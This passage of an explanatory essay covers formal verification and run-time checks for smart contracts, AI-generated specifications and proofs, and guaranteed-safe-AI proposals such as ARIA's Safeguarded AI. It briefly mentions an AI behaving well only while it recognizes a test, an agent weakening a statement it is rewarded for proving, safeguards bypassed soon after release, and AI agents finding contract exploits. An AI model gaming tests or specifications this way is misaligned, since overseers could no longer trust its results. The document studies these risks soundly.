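"Code is law" is an old slogan meaning that users of a contract agree to whatever its code does. In a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* (2025), a list of predictions from a venture capital firm, Daejun Park proposed replacing it with "spec is law". Park, a co-author of KEVM, works at a16z crypto, the firm's cryptocurrency arm. Under his proposal, developers would prove properties of the whole system before deployment, instead of a few hand-picked local ones, and keep those properties in the deployed code as assertions that every transaction must satisfy. Many protocols are already adopting such checks, according to DL News' *A16z Crypto wants DeFi to ditch 'code is law'*.

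Park wrote that "almost every exploit to date would have tripped one of these checks", but gave no figures. The claim depends on which checks a team would have written. The Balancer theft violated neither of the two solvency properties that Certora had proved, so enforcing them at run time would not have stopped it.

*Specification is Law* (Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier academic scheme with nearly the same name, applies the idea to upgrades. It proposes that a contract's specification should be immutable and its code replaceable. A service outside the blockchain, called the trusted deployer, checks that the code has exactly the variables and public functions listed in the specification, then runs an automatic verifier called solc-verify. Only code that passes goes onto the blockchain. Every later version must pass against the same specification, and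 only the deployer can install it.

These rules would have kept `donateToReserves` out of Euler, because they don't allow an upgrade to add a public function. But Euler added that function to fix an earlier bug, so the developers would have needed a different fix.

The researchers tried the verifier on 50 versions of token contracts from 12 public code repositories. Each check took about one to nine seconds. The verifier reported errors in 12 versions and could not finish checking one. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, in one version of Uniswap's token code, a spender's allowance stays the same after a transfer if it was set to the largest possible number. The specification forbids this, but many tokens are deliberately designed this way so that the number means unlimited permission. A project that had fixed the stricter rule at creation could never add this feature.

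A missing property would be just as permanent. Antonino and colleagues treat checking the specification as a separate problem, and their scheme does not cover errors in how contracts interact. Users also have to trust the deployer, a problem the researchers hoped to address with secure hardware.

### Transactions that carry a theorem

Bjørner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theorem-Carrying-Transaction*, combine proof with run-time checking. Under their protocol, every transaction must come with a theorem of this form:

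if the transaction calls function f, condition φ holds at the start, and execution follows path p, then S holds at the end

A path is the sequence of branches and calls that the program takes. Because each theorem concerns a single path, the prover doesn't have to handle loops or unknown contracts, and the proof is usually automatic. Developers prove theorems for the normal paths before launch and store them on the network. When a user's transaction arrives, the network's computers only need to check φ, run the code and confirm that it followed the theorem's path. If it didn't, the transaction reverts.

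A reentrant call follows an unusual path, so no stored theorem covers it. The attacker would have to supply one, even if the developers had never heard of reentrancy. In the researchers' example, a flawed token lets an attacker multiply a balance through repeated calls. A theorem for that path is provable if φ requires the attacker's balance to be zero, but then the attacker has no balance to multiply.

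The extra work slowed the processing of simple token transactions by 0.20% and of Uniswap V2 transactions by 0.52% to 0.58%. An older method that inserts checks into the token's code had a reported slowdown of 24%. Analyzing and proving a new path took roughly five to ten seconds on a workstation, but this has to be done only once per path. The system is still a prototype, and adopting it would require a change to Ethereum's protocol and agreement among all of Ethereum's computers on which theorems have been proved.

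Stating φ also revealed conditions that the design had left implicit. For example, Uniswap's constant-product equation requires that the recipient of a swap is not the pool itself. When the researchers broke that condition in a test, the pool took in 20 units of one token and its holdings of the other did not fall. The trader loses in this case, unlike in Dexter's similar sale to itself.

Bjørner and colleagues acknowledge that "safety is only as high as the safety spec goes". Their own Uniswap theorem, for example, establishes the constant-product equation for exact real numbers, although the contract rounds to whole numbers. A theorem like that would not have ruled out Balancer's swaps, whose only fault was the rounding.

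### How much foresight a check needs

A run-time check, like a proof, enforces only what somebody thought to specify. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) argue for such checks in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, but their study also provides the best evidence of how serious this limitation is. For each real attack on Ethereum contracts that they studied, they tried to write one check that would have stopped it. Two researchers worked separately on each case for up to eight hours, with access to published explanations of the theft. They then added the check to the contract and replayed the attack on a copy of the blockchain.

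All 28 checks in the final collection stopped their attacks, but Bobadilla and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from how they built the collection. They failed to write checks for 25 more attacks, which they attribute to limited time and knowledge of the protocols. They therefore succeeded only about half the time, even though they knew how each theft had worked. Three automatic tools, working without that knowledge, together produced only two of the 28 checks.

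The researchers also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see whether the checks would have interfered with normal use. The outcome was the same for 98.3% of them, but two busy tokens accounted for 93% of those transactions. In the other contracts, the checks changed the outcome of about 19% of transactions. Some of the blocked transactions were earlier thefts, but others were legitimate. At Yearn, an investment protocol, the check would have blocked 88 of 93 calls, all from an automated account doing routine maintenance.

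Writing exact properties therefore takes a lot of foresight, and a hasty one can do damage. Broad limits take less foresight, because someone who caps the amount that can leave a contract has to anticipate only that a theft would move an unusual amount of money, not how the thief would do it.

In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested limits of this kind on 27 Ethereum attacks from February 2020 to August 2022. The attacks hit 42 contracts and cost more than $300,000 each and more than $2 billion in total. The researchers collected 23 general types of check from research, audits and existing protocols. Their tool, Trace2Inv, then set the numbers for each contract from the first 70% of its transactions, so it might cap withdrawals at the largest one so far. They used the remaining 30% to measure how often each check would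 have blocked honest users.

An attack on the investment protocol Harvest Finance in October 2020 shows why this can work. The thief manipulated a price and took about $33.8 million from two of the protocol's vaults. In one of them, the attack withdrew more money and used more gas than any earlier transaction, so it was recognizable as abnormal even to someone who didn't understand the price manipulation.

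The researchers also judged by hand whether an attacker who knew about a check could have adapted and made a similar profit.

| Check | Attacks stopped, of 27 | Of these, attacker could adapt | Other transactions blocked (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on gas available when a function starts | 18 | 17 | 2.4% |
| Cap on values used to calculate a transfer | 18 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Cap on tokens leaving in one call | 17 | 5 | 0.4% |
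| Only accounts run by people may call, not contracts | 15 | 0 | 0.2% |
| No deposit and withdrawal in the same block | 11 | 1 | 0% |
| Standard reentrancy lock | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The gas limit looks best only if attackers don't know about it. The cap on outgoing tokens is more useful because it hinders attackers more than honest users. The researchers sampled ten honest transactions that the cap blocked, and in each one the user could have split the transfer into smaller ones. Attackers often can't do this because flash loans, which 17 of the 27 attacks used, last for only one transaction.

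Combining checks helped. One combination stopped 23 attacks but blocked 3.99% of other transactions, and another stopped 20 and blocked 0.28%. In four contracts, the checks increased gas costs by between 0% and 0.68%. The 0.68% figure assumes the use of a low-gas form of temporary storage that Ethereum introduced in 2024. Without it, the increase in that contract was 4.09%.

These results are probably too optimistic for a contract deployed today. Chen and colleagues chose the best combinations by testing them on the same attacks. Both combinations also include the rule against calls from contracts, and they warned that a planned change to Ethereum would let attackers avoid this rule. In May 2025, Ethereum adopted a similar change that lets ordinary accounts run code.

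Still, a single crude cap stopped 12 of the 27 attacks in a way the attacker could not have avoided, and it required no knowledge of the flaws. That answers much of the objection, but not all of it. General checks can't replace specific ones. Of 2,181 checks the researchers found in 63 audited projects, 62% fitted none of their general categories, mostly because each made sense for only one protocol.

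In Balancer's pools, a broad limit could have substituted for a property that nobody enforced. According to ForkLog, the flaw let a pool's holdings fall temporarily below a critical minimum, and the theft depended on this. A rule that no swap may leave a pool nearly empty would have kept the rounding errors small, even if nobody had noticed them. The contract would have had to check this rule after every swap, because a trader could refill the pool before the end of the batch.

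### Limits and delays

A cap on each call does not limit the total, since a thief may be able to call again. A cap per hour does, provided that somebody eventually stops the theft. If at most c can leave in any clock hour and the theft goes on for t whole hours, it can run into t + 1 of these periods, so

largest possible loss = c · (t + 1)

For a $100 million fund with a limit of $2 million an hour and a team that responds in two hours, that is $6 million. The limit works the same way whatever the flaw is, even if no code is at fault, so it would have applied to the false message that KelpDAO's single signer approved.

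The same limit applies to honest depositors. If they all withdraw from the $100 million fund, the last will wait 50 hours, perhaps while prices fall. A thief who withdraws first also uses up the allowance. A higher limit shortens the wait but raises the possible loss in the same proportion.

Even a very short delay can be effective. The rule against depositing and withdrawing in the same block makes a user wait about 12 seconds, and in the study it stopped 11 attacks without blocking any other transaction. An attacker using a flash loan must repay it before the wait is over. Longer delays suit decisions about the contract itself. A delay like MakerDAO's would have given people at Beanstalk time to react to the borrowed votes.

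### What Balancer could and could not stop

During the November 2025 theft, Balancer could pause only some of its pools. An automatic system run by the security firm Hypernative triggered emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. A minute later, it had frozen every version 6 Composable Stable Pool that Balancer could pause. Balancer also disabled the contract that created new vulnerable pools and switched on Recovery Mode, which lets depositors withdraw their share of a pool's tokens without using the pool's price formula.

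The older version 5 pools lost the most. Balancer could pause them only for a fixed period after their creation. That period had expired, so nobody could stop these pools, which had the same flaw and still held large sums.

Other exchanges had copied the code of Balancer's version 2. Bankless counted 27 copies, most holding little money, and reported that attackers took $3.4 million from one on the Sonic blockchain. About $12 million was at risk in an exchange built from the same code on the Berachain blockchain. The operators of Berachain's computers stopped the entire blockchain two hours into the attack. Rekt reports that a friendly hacker rescued $12.86 million there.

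Xeonus and 0xDanko mention that Balancer had also adopted the SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement, which gives rescuers advance permission to take threatened money into safekeeping during an attack. According to Balancer's own account, reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, emergency measures and rescuers protected or recovered 38% of $121.1 million. The 38% includes money that the thieves never took, so it doesn't measure how much victims got back.

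### The price of a stop button

Many people use DeFi because they want a contract that nobody controls. Anyone who can pause a contract can keep honest users from their money, including a thief who steals the pause key or a government that pressures its holder. Even after a well-meant pause, borrowers in a lending protocol may lose their collateral in a liquidation because they couldn't add to it during the pause.

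Stopping a whole blockchain affects even more people. When Berachain halted, none of its users could make transactions, including those who had never used the exchange. The halt also showed that a contract without an owner can still depend on people, since the operators of its blockchain may agree to stop it.

Developers can narrow the power to pause by letting its holder stop trading but not withdrawals, as Recovery Mode allows, or stop the contract but not move any money. They can also let the power expire, as Balancer did. An expiry date makes sense if most serious bugs show up soon after launch, but the rounding flaw had been in Balancer's code for about four years. Trail of Bits now counts monitoring and secondary controls among the practices that teams need, but monitoring helps little if nobody can act on an alarm. A project that gives up its power to pause should therefore tell depositors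 the date well in advance, so that those who relied on that power can move their money.

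## Using AI to write specifications and proofs

Some gaps in earlier proofs came partly from a lack of time. Dexter's specifier had to help the verifiers finish, and MakerDAO's proofs fell behind its code. Since 2025, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made proofs much faster to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

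Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, expects similar time savings. In July 2025, it spent four person-weeks proving by hand that, in a model of its design, every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. It now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof, which would cut the time to less than one person-week.

LLMs are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. A small checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025). But "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify", as Wayne wrote in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), and no program can check whether a specification matches what people want. Anyone who remembers school algebra can read Fermat's Last Theorem and confirm that Claude proved the right statement, but the specification for an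 exchange has to come from someone who knows what the exchange owes its users.

| Step | What AI changes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing properties | It suggests many candidates | What the contract owes its users |
| Writing them formally | It produces valid notation | Whether the notation means what they intended |
| Stating assumptions | It can list what a proof relies on | Whether the assumptions are true of the real system |
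| Proving | It does most of the work | Very little, if the statement is right |
| Finding counterexamples | It often succeeds when asked | Whether the code or the property is wrong |

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest published project of this kind is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification startup. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for fuzzing open-source software, and their developers had already written small test programs that feed generated inputs to a library and check for failures. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications.

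EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what Claude proved. For each of the 239 test programs, the theorem is roughly:

for every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. An assertion is a check the programmer wrote into the code.

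The proofs cover compiled programs, so they do not depend on a compiler being correct, whereas a proof of the source code of Curve's pools would have. They do depend on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design, and they assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program that contains all the library code it needs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that problems with multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware remain possible. Most phones and computers use other processors, so they run a different compiled version from the one Claude verified. A test program may also call only some of a library's functions, so the rest of the library can still have bugs.

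Even so, the scale is new. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks, and OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some of the theorems therefore hold only for the fixed code, and a library's users benefit once its developers adopt the fixes.

Anthropic and Theorem could work on so many libraries because almost no program should crash, whatever its purpose, so nobody had to find out what each library's users wanted. Smart contracts have no universal property that is nearly as useful. Dexter, Euler and Balancer's pools lost money without crashing, and a contract that does crash just reverts the transaction.

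In two other parts of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows a published standard, which served as a record of what people wanted, and wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language. It proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the exceptions were known edge cases. This comparison tested the specification as well as the code, since both could have contained the same misunderstanding of Python.

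Software beneath the proved code can still fail. In *log who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes describes using an AI agent to attack a compression library verified in Lean. The proved theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under one gigabyte. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory vulnerabilities in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

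### How AI generates specifications

PropertyGPT, the 2024 tool that detected 17 of 24 past attacks, relied on properties that experts had written for other contracts. Given a new function, it looked up similar code in its collection and had an LLM adapt the properties written for that code. It sent compiler errors back to the LLM for correction, ranked the resulting properties and gave the most promising ones to a prover. This is an efficient way to reuse expert knowledge about one exchange when checking another, but it works less well for dangers that no expert has written a property about.

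Fu, Xu and Kim (2025), in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs*, describe MSG, which starts from the code. It works as follows:

1. The user names a function, and MSG collects the other code that the function depends on.
2. Four LLM agents each write one kind of clause. They cover when the function must fail, which stored data it may change, what results it must give, and what stays true throughout each loop.
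3. Another agent merges the clauses into one specification.
4. The Move Prover checks the code against it. If the check fails, MSG returns the error or counterexample to the agents, who try again.
5. If the check succeeds, MSG runs a simple form of mutation testing by deleting random pieces of the code. The agents then try to fill the gaps that this reveals.

MSG repeats this for up to five rounds. Fu and colleagues tested it on 357 functions from the core libraries of the Aptos blockchain, using OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. The prover accepted specifications for 300 functions, or 84%. A simpler version, in which one agent wrote all the clauses, succeeded on 191.

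The researchers also compared MSG's specifications with ones that experts had written for the same libraries. MSG's specifications implied 509 of the experts' 620 clauses, or 82%, and included 291 clauses that the experts had left out. Most of the clauses MSG missed were conditions under which a function must fail. These conditions matter for security. For example, MakerDAO's `flip.kick` needed one to prevent strangers from starting an auction.

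### Whether the specification repeats the code's mistakes

In the test of MSG, a specification counted as successful if the prover accepted it, meaning it agreed with the code. That is a reasonable measure if the code is right, but a specification that agrees with faulty code may define the fault as correct behavior.

Suppose MSG had to specify the toy vault's move function, which doesn't check who is calling it. An agent could accurately write that the function fails if the "from" balance is too small and otherwise moves the money. The prover would accept this specification, and deleting pieces of the code would not reveal the missing check, because the code has no caller check to delete.

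Suppose instead that an agent proposed the ownership rule, that a call may lower only the caller's own balance. The prover would return Bob's theft as a counterexample. MSG would treat this as a mistake in the specification and prompt the agent to correct it, and after a few rounds the agent would probably have removed the one useful rule. A tool with this design should show a person every clause it rejected because of a counterexample.

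Fu and colleagues say developers commonly write the code first and the specification later, and they built MSG for those developers. A specification that describes existing behavior can help them notice when an upgrade accidentally changes it. But Xu, one of the three who built MSG, had warned in the Diem study that specifications that repeat the code add little assurance.

A generated property can describe what code should do rather than what it currently does. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers properties code should satisfy, then tests the code against them on many inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used Python packages such as NumPy and Pandas, and developers have fixed several of them. The properties that exposed these bugs can't have been copied from the code's behavior, because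 the code violated them.

Names, documentation and similar functions elsewhere can give a model clues about what the programmers wanted. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, describes how Claude wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs for a protocol, using a research paper as its reference and with people supervising. But documents can be wrong, and a model that relied on the comment in Balancer's code would have wrongly concluded that the rounding was harmless.

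### Vacuous and weak statements

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence on how often AI-written specifications are wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with specifications, but the measurements come from other researchers.

An AI system called Kimina translated a deliberately false claim into Lean: "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 9 · 5 = 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. This is the kind of vacuous rule that Certora's sanity checks look for. Every specially trained translator tested made similar silent corrections.

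| What AI wrote | Passed the automatic check | Matched what it described |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Models of real computer systems in TLA+, a specification language | Nearly 100% | About 46% |

In the first row, roughly a third of the statements that compiled differed in meaning from the original. Neither row concerns smart contracts, so the rates for contracts may differ. Still, the gap between the columns is a good reason not to assume a specification is correct because it compiles.

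The TLA+ models show that, besides copying the code, an AI can specify the wrong system. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, it essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, so a proof about it would have applied to the textbook design and not to the software in use.

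Asking a second model to review the first one's specification catches only some of the errors. In a study of Verus, a verifier for Rust, LLM-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong results and rejected correct ones. LLM judges missed a quarter of these failures. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. A team can reduce that risk by settling the statement before the proof begins and not letting the agent that writes the proof change it.

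Sorensen lists writing formal specifications among the things AI is great at, but concludes that "AI will still write bad specs". A model can be fluent in the notation and still choose the wrong statement to prove. Sorensen adds that automatic proofs give people more time for specifications. If AI had done the Dexter proof, Nomadic Labs could have spent most of the four person-weeks the proof took working out who should be allowed to sell whose tokens.

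### Having AI look for a violation

In *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026), by contrast, a person writes the property and a model looks for a case that violates it.

A person writes the property as a Solidity test with blanks for the unknown contracts, transactions and numbers. GPT-5 fills in the blanks, and the tool runs the completed program. If every assertion in the test holds, the program demonstrates the violation. If not, the tool returns details of the failure to the model, which can try again up to three times. A person also has to confirm that the model filled each blank with the right kind of thing. When the model finds no violation, the tool outputs "true?", with a question mark because the property has not been proved.

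The researchers tested Neuroforger on 17 versions of one simple bank contract, most of which they had modified by hand. It produced working counterexamples for 48 of 52 violated properties and raised no false alarms on the 57 that held. The researchers excluded one more violation because demonstrating it would take 2²⁵⁶ − 1 function calls. The results are excellent, but a bank with two functions is far simpler than Balancer. The method also can't handle properties such as "users can always get their money out", because no single run can show that every possible way of withdrawing it fails.

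One of the properties was that a successful withdrawal leaves everyone else's balance unchanged. The withdrawal code changes only the caller's balance, and the Certora Prover reported the property as true, but GPT-5 found that it was false. The bank pays by calling the recipient. If the recipient is a contract, it can respond by having a second contract make a deposit, which raises the second contract's balance before the withdrawal ends.

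Nobody loses money in this counterexample. The property is too strict, and the toy vault's ownership rule would allow the deposit because it only forbids reducing other people's balances. Neuroforger can therefore show that the code and the property conflict, but a person has to decide which one to change.

A formal property can also help a model find a bug that it misses in an ordinary review. In June 2026, Category Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a bug that had crashed one computer on Monad's test network. The model never found the bug when it was repeatedly given the faulty code and a design document. Category Labs then gave it a formal specification of the function and asked it to sketch a proof. Claude produced a wrong proof, but it found the bug when asked for a counterexample in the same conversation.

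The company tried only a few bugs, and in some cases newer models found bugs without a specification that older models had found only with one. Still, it takes little effort to follow the company's advice, which is to state the property, ask for counterexamples, correct the design and ask again, and only then attempt a proof. Otherwise an agent may spend days trying to prove something false.

The property that Monad transactions can pay their fees was stated well, but proving it did not rule out reverting too many of them. An internal review later found that Monad was reverting some transactions unnecessarily. Category Labs says it would have avoided this by also proving that the system reverts a transaction only when accepting it could leave a later one unable to pay.

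### Specifications older than the attackers

Models have become much better at finding flaws in contracts. In earlier tests that Bartoletti and Lipparini cite, GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time when judging whether a contract had a given property, and GPT-5 was right about 92% of the time. The blockchain research firm Four Pillars reported on a December 2025 study in which Anthropic's AI agents found contract exploits worth $4.6 million, including flaws in code that was not in the models' training data.

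Simple tools may be enough to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using LLMs to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best, which can help both defenders and thieves.

A proof does not get weaker as attackers improve, because it covers every execution that meets its assumptions, including any that an AI might discover. But people's reasons for leaving a property out can become outdated. If an attacker has a chance p of finding a flaw worth v, and the search costs c, the search pays when

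p · v > c

Suppose a search by experts costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in ten. The search is profitable only if the flaw is worth more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200 at the same success rate, the flaw only has to be worth more than $2,000. Small copies of a well-known exchange, such as the many copies of Balancer's version 2, then become worth searching.

OpenZeppelin rated Balancer's early rounding errors as low severity, and Trail of Bits left the severity of a later one undetermined. Both judgments depended partly on whether anyone could find a profitable way to combine small errors. AI makes that kind of search easier. If owners of old contracts left out a property or accepted a finding because an attack seemed impractical, they should reconsider that decision.

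That review also takes less work with AI. A team can ask a model to check its old code for violations of a few general properties, such as the rule that no user operation lowers the value of a share. If the model finds a counterexample in an immutable contract, the team can't repair the contract, and publishing the counterexample would help thieves. The owners would have to get the money out first, as the rescuers did with Dexter.

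## What the cases imply for proofs that AI systems are safe

Some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for a general-purpose AI system, so there is no direct evidence of how one would fail. But it would have much the same structure as a proof about a smart contract, and such proofs have a long record of failures.

### The proposals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AGI that provably satisfies requirements that people specify. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee control over it.

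Their plan does not require anyone to understand how an AI reaches its decisions. They reason that an AI's computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so even an inscrutable AI could be useful if it had to prove that each action it recommends is safe. They expect AI-powered theorem proving to make such proofs increasingly routine. They also distinguish between AGI turning out to be safe and people having extremely high confidence that it is. Balancer's pools illustrate the difference, because they operated safely for about four years before somebody exploited the way they rounded numbers.

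Tegmark and Omohundro were also among the 17 researchers behind a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

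Let W be the set of worlds that the world model allows, S the specification and δ the highest acceptable risk. The guarantee then has roughly this form:

for every world w in W: the probability that the AI violates S in w is at most δ

If δ is zero, this is nearly the same as the theorem about a contract. The AI takes the place of the code, and the world model takes the place of both the model of Ethereum's machine and the assumptions about tokens, prices and operators. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possible effects. They accept a formal proof, a reliable upper bound on the risk, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

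Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even a long record of success is weaker evidence than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of doing the same. They also point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars, and then the record no longer applies.

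### Where ARIA's program stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it.

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeeper" systems that check it against such guarantees.

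In November 2025 ARIA's Safeguarded AI program cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning it needed. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, explains that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy networks. According to the program's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

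The program now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents write proofs, and applies them mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight security projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. By the time the program ends in late 2027, it may have shown that AI can cheaply prove important software secure, which would be a major achievement. But we will have learned much less from it about whether anyone can write a world model for a general-purpose AI that acts among people.

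The security projects do try to guard against flawed specifications. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that "the specification itself may be incomplete", that a threat model may omit real attacks and that assumptions may fail in deployment. An independent team therefore attacks each verified system. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and prove their software, the attackers have one week to try to break it, and the last week is for reviewing both sides' work. ARIA requires the builders to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

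### Comparing the parts

Suppose a team proves that a warehouse robot never touches a person while the robot is moving. The world model assumes that people walk at no more than 2 meters per second, and that the robot takes one second and one meter to stop. The robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 meters, which leaves 2 meters for the person's movement and 1 meter for its own. The proof is correct, but it could still fail to protect people in the same ways as a proof about a smart contract.

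| Part of the claim | Fault | Warehouse robot | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | Missing property | The robot may push a shelf onto someone | Balancer's proofs did not cover swap prices |
| World model | False assumption | Someone runs at 5 meters per second | The proof about Uniswap V1 assumed that tokens never call back |
| Certificate | Vacuous rule | In the model, people and the robot are never in the building together | A stand-in address made CertiK's prover accept any result |

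If the person were running, the robot would need to brake at 6 meters. In the last row, the certificate would hold for any robot, including one with no brakes. The verifiers could find this out the way CertiK did, by breaking the system on purpose.

Supporters of these proposals have themselves described the faults in the first two rows. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it is difficult to specify a complex task without "a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". They give this as a reason AI is dangerous, but it applies equally to a safety specification. ARIA's call for proposals covers both incomplete specifications and false assumptions. Matching these warnings to particular contract failures is an inference from the contract record, as is the entire last row.

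Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several safety specifications at once because a single adequate one is hard to write. Balancer's history suggests that this works only if the specifications have different gaps. Certora proved two properties of Balancer's pools, and both concerned solvency.

A certificate can also be sound but apply to a different system from the one in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building evidence-based safety arguments, judges a formal proof partly by how well the verified model corresponds to the implemented system. Ammann's thesis raises the same problem for regulators, who need good reason to believe that a vendor's proof is about the vendor's actual product. With smart contracts, anyone can compare the deployed bytecode with the code that a report names. An AI developer, however, may retrain a model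 every few weeks and run it on a remote server. A certificate for last month's model would then not cover the current one, just as Euler's early audits did not cover its later upgrade.

### Where the faults lie in other verified software

The same pattern appears in verified software unrelated to money. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate to provide one service. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or gave customers incorrect results, and others invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give. The researchers traced the bugs to violations of a wide range of assumptions.

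The faults were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the operating system. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, and mentions whether a server carries out a request at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank's server to pay a bill, receives no reply and sends the request again. A fully verified server may pay the bill twice if its specification allows it to carry out both requests.

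The paper also has a result that favors verification. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quoted the finding that none of the bugs were in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking. The researchers contrasted this with unverified systems, where people had found many protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied that the fair comparison was with systems checked by other techniques for the same cost. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that proofs are worth the money, but it doesn't affect the evidence about where the remaining faults were.

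In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the interface between proved code and code trusted without proof. Kobeissi counted 13 vulnerabilities that had escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, and placed nine of them in unverified code. In one, different versions of the code used different byte orders, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter could overflow and cause the library to reuse a number that is safe to use only once.

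CE Labs disputes part of this. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, quotes CE Labs's statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The disagreement matters for CE Labs's reputation, but even by Kobeissi's count most of the vulnerabilities were outside the proofs. The harm came partly from users not knowing what the proofs covered. CE Labs's response, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), stresses the need for precision about guarantees and says that the company has begun to revise its documentation.

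Even if somebody proved a property of an AI model, the system would still depend on cameras, chips, networks and an operating system. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system to include its hardware and physical parts, so a full guarantee would have to cover all of these. ARIA wants to extend proofs downward from source code to compiled programs and eventually to processors, because attackers can still operate in any layer below the verified one. ARIA acknowledges that this is not yet feasible for most systems, partly because manufacturers describe their processors' behavior only in long and ambiguous documents.

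### Why AI should be harder than contracts

Contract verifiers have several advantages. The Ethereum Virtual Machine has an exact, well-tested definition, the code is short, and financial loss is a number, so "no operation lowers the value of a share" can be written as a one-line inequality. Verifiers still left out properties that mattered. An AI that acts in the physical world offers none of these advantages, so its specification and world model are likely to have more gaps.

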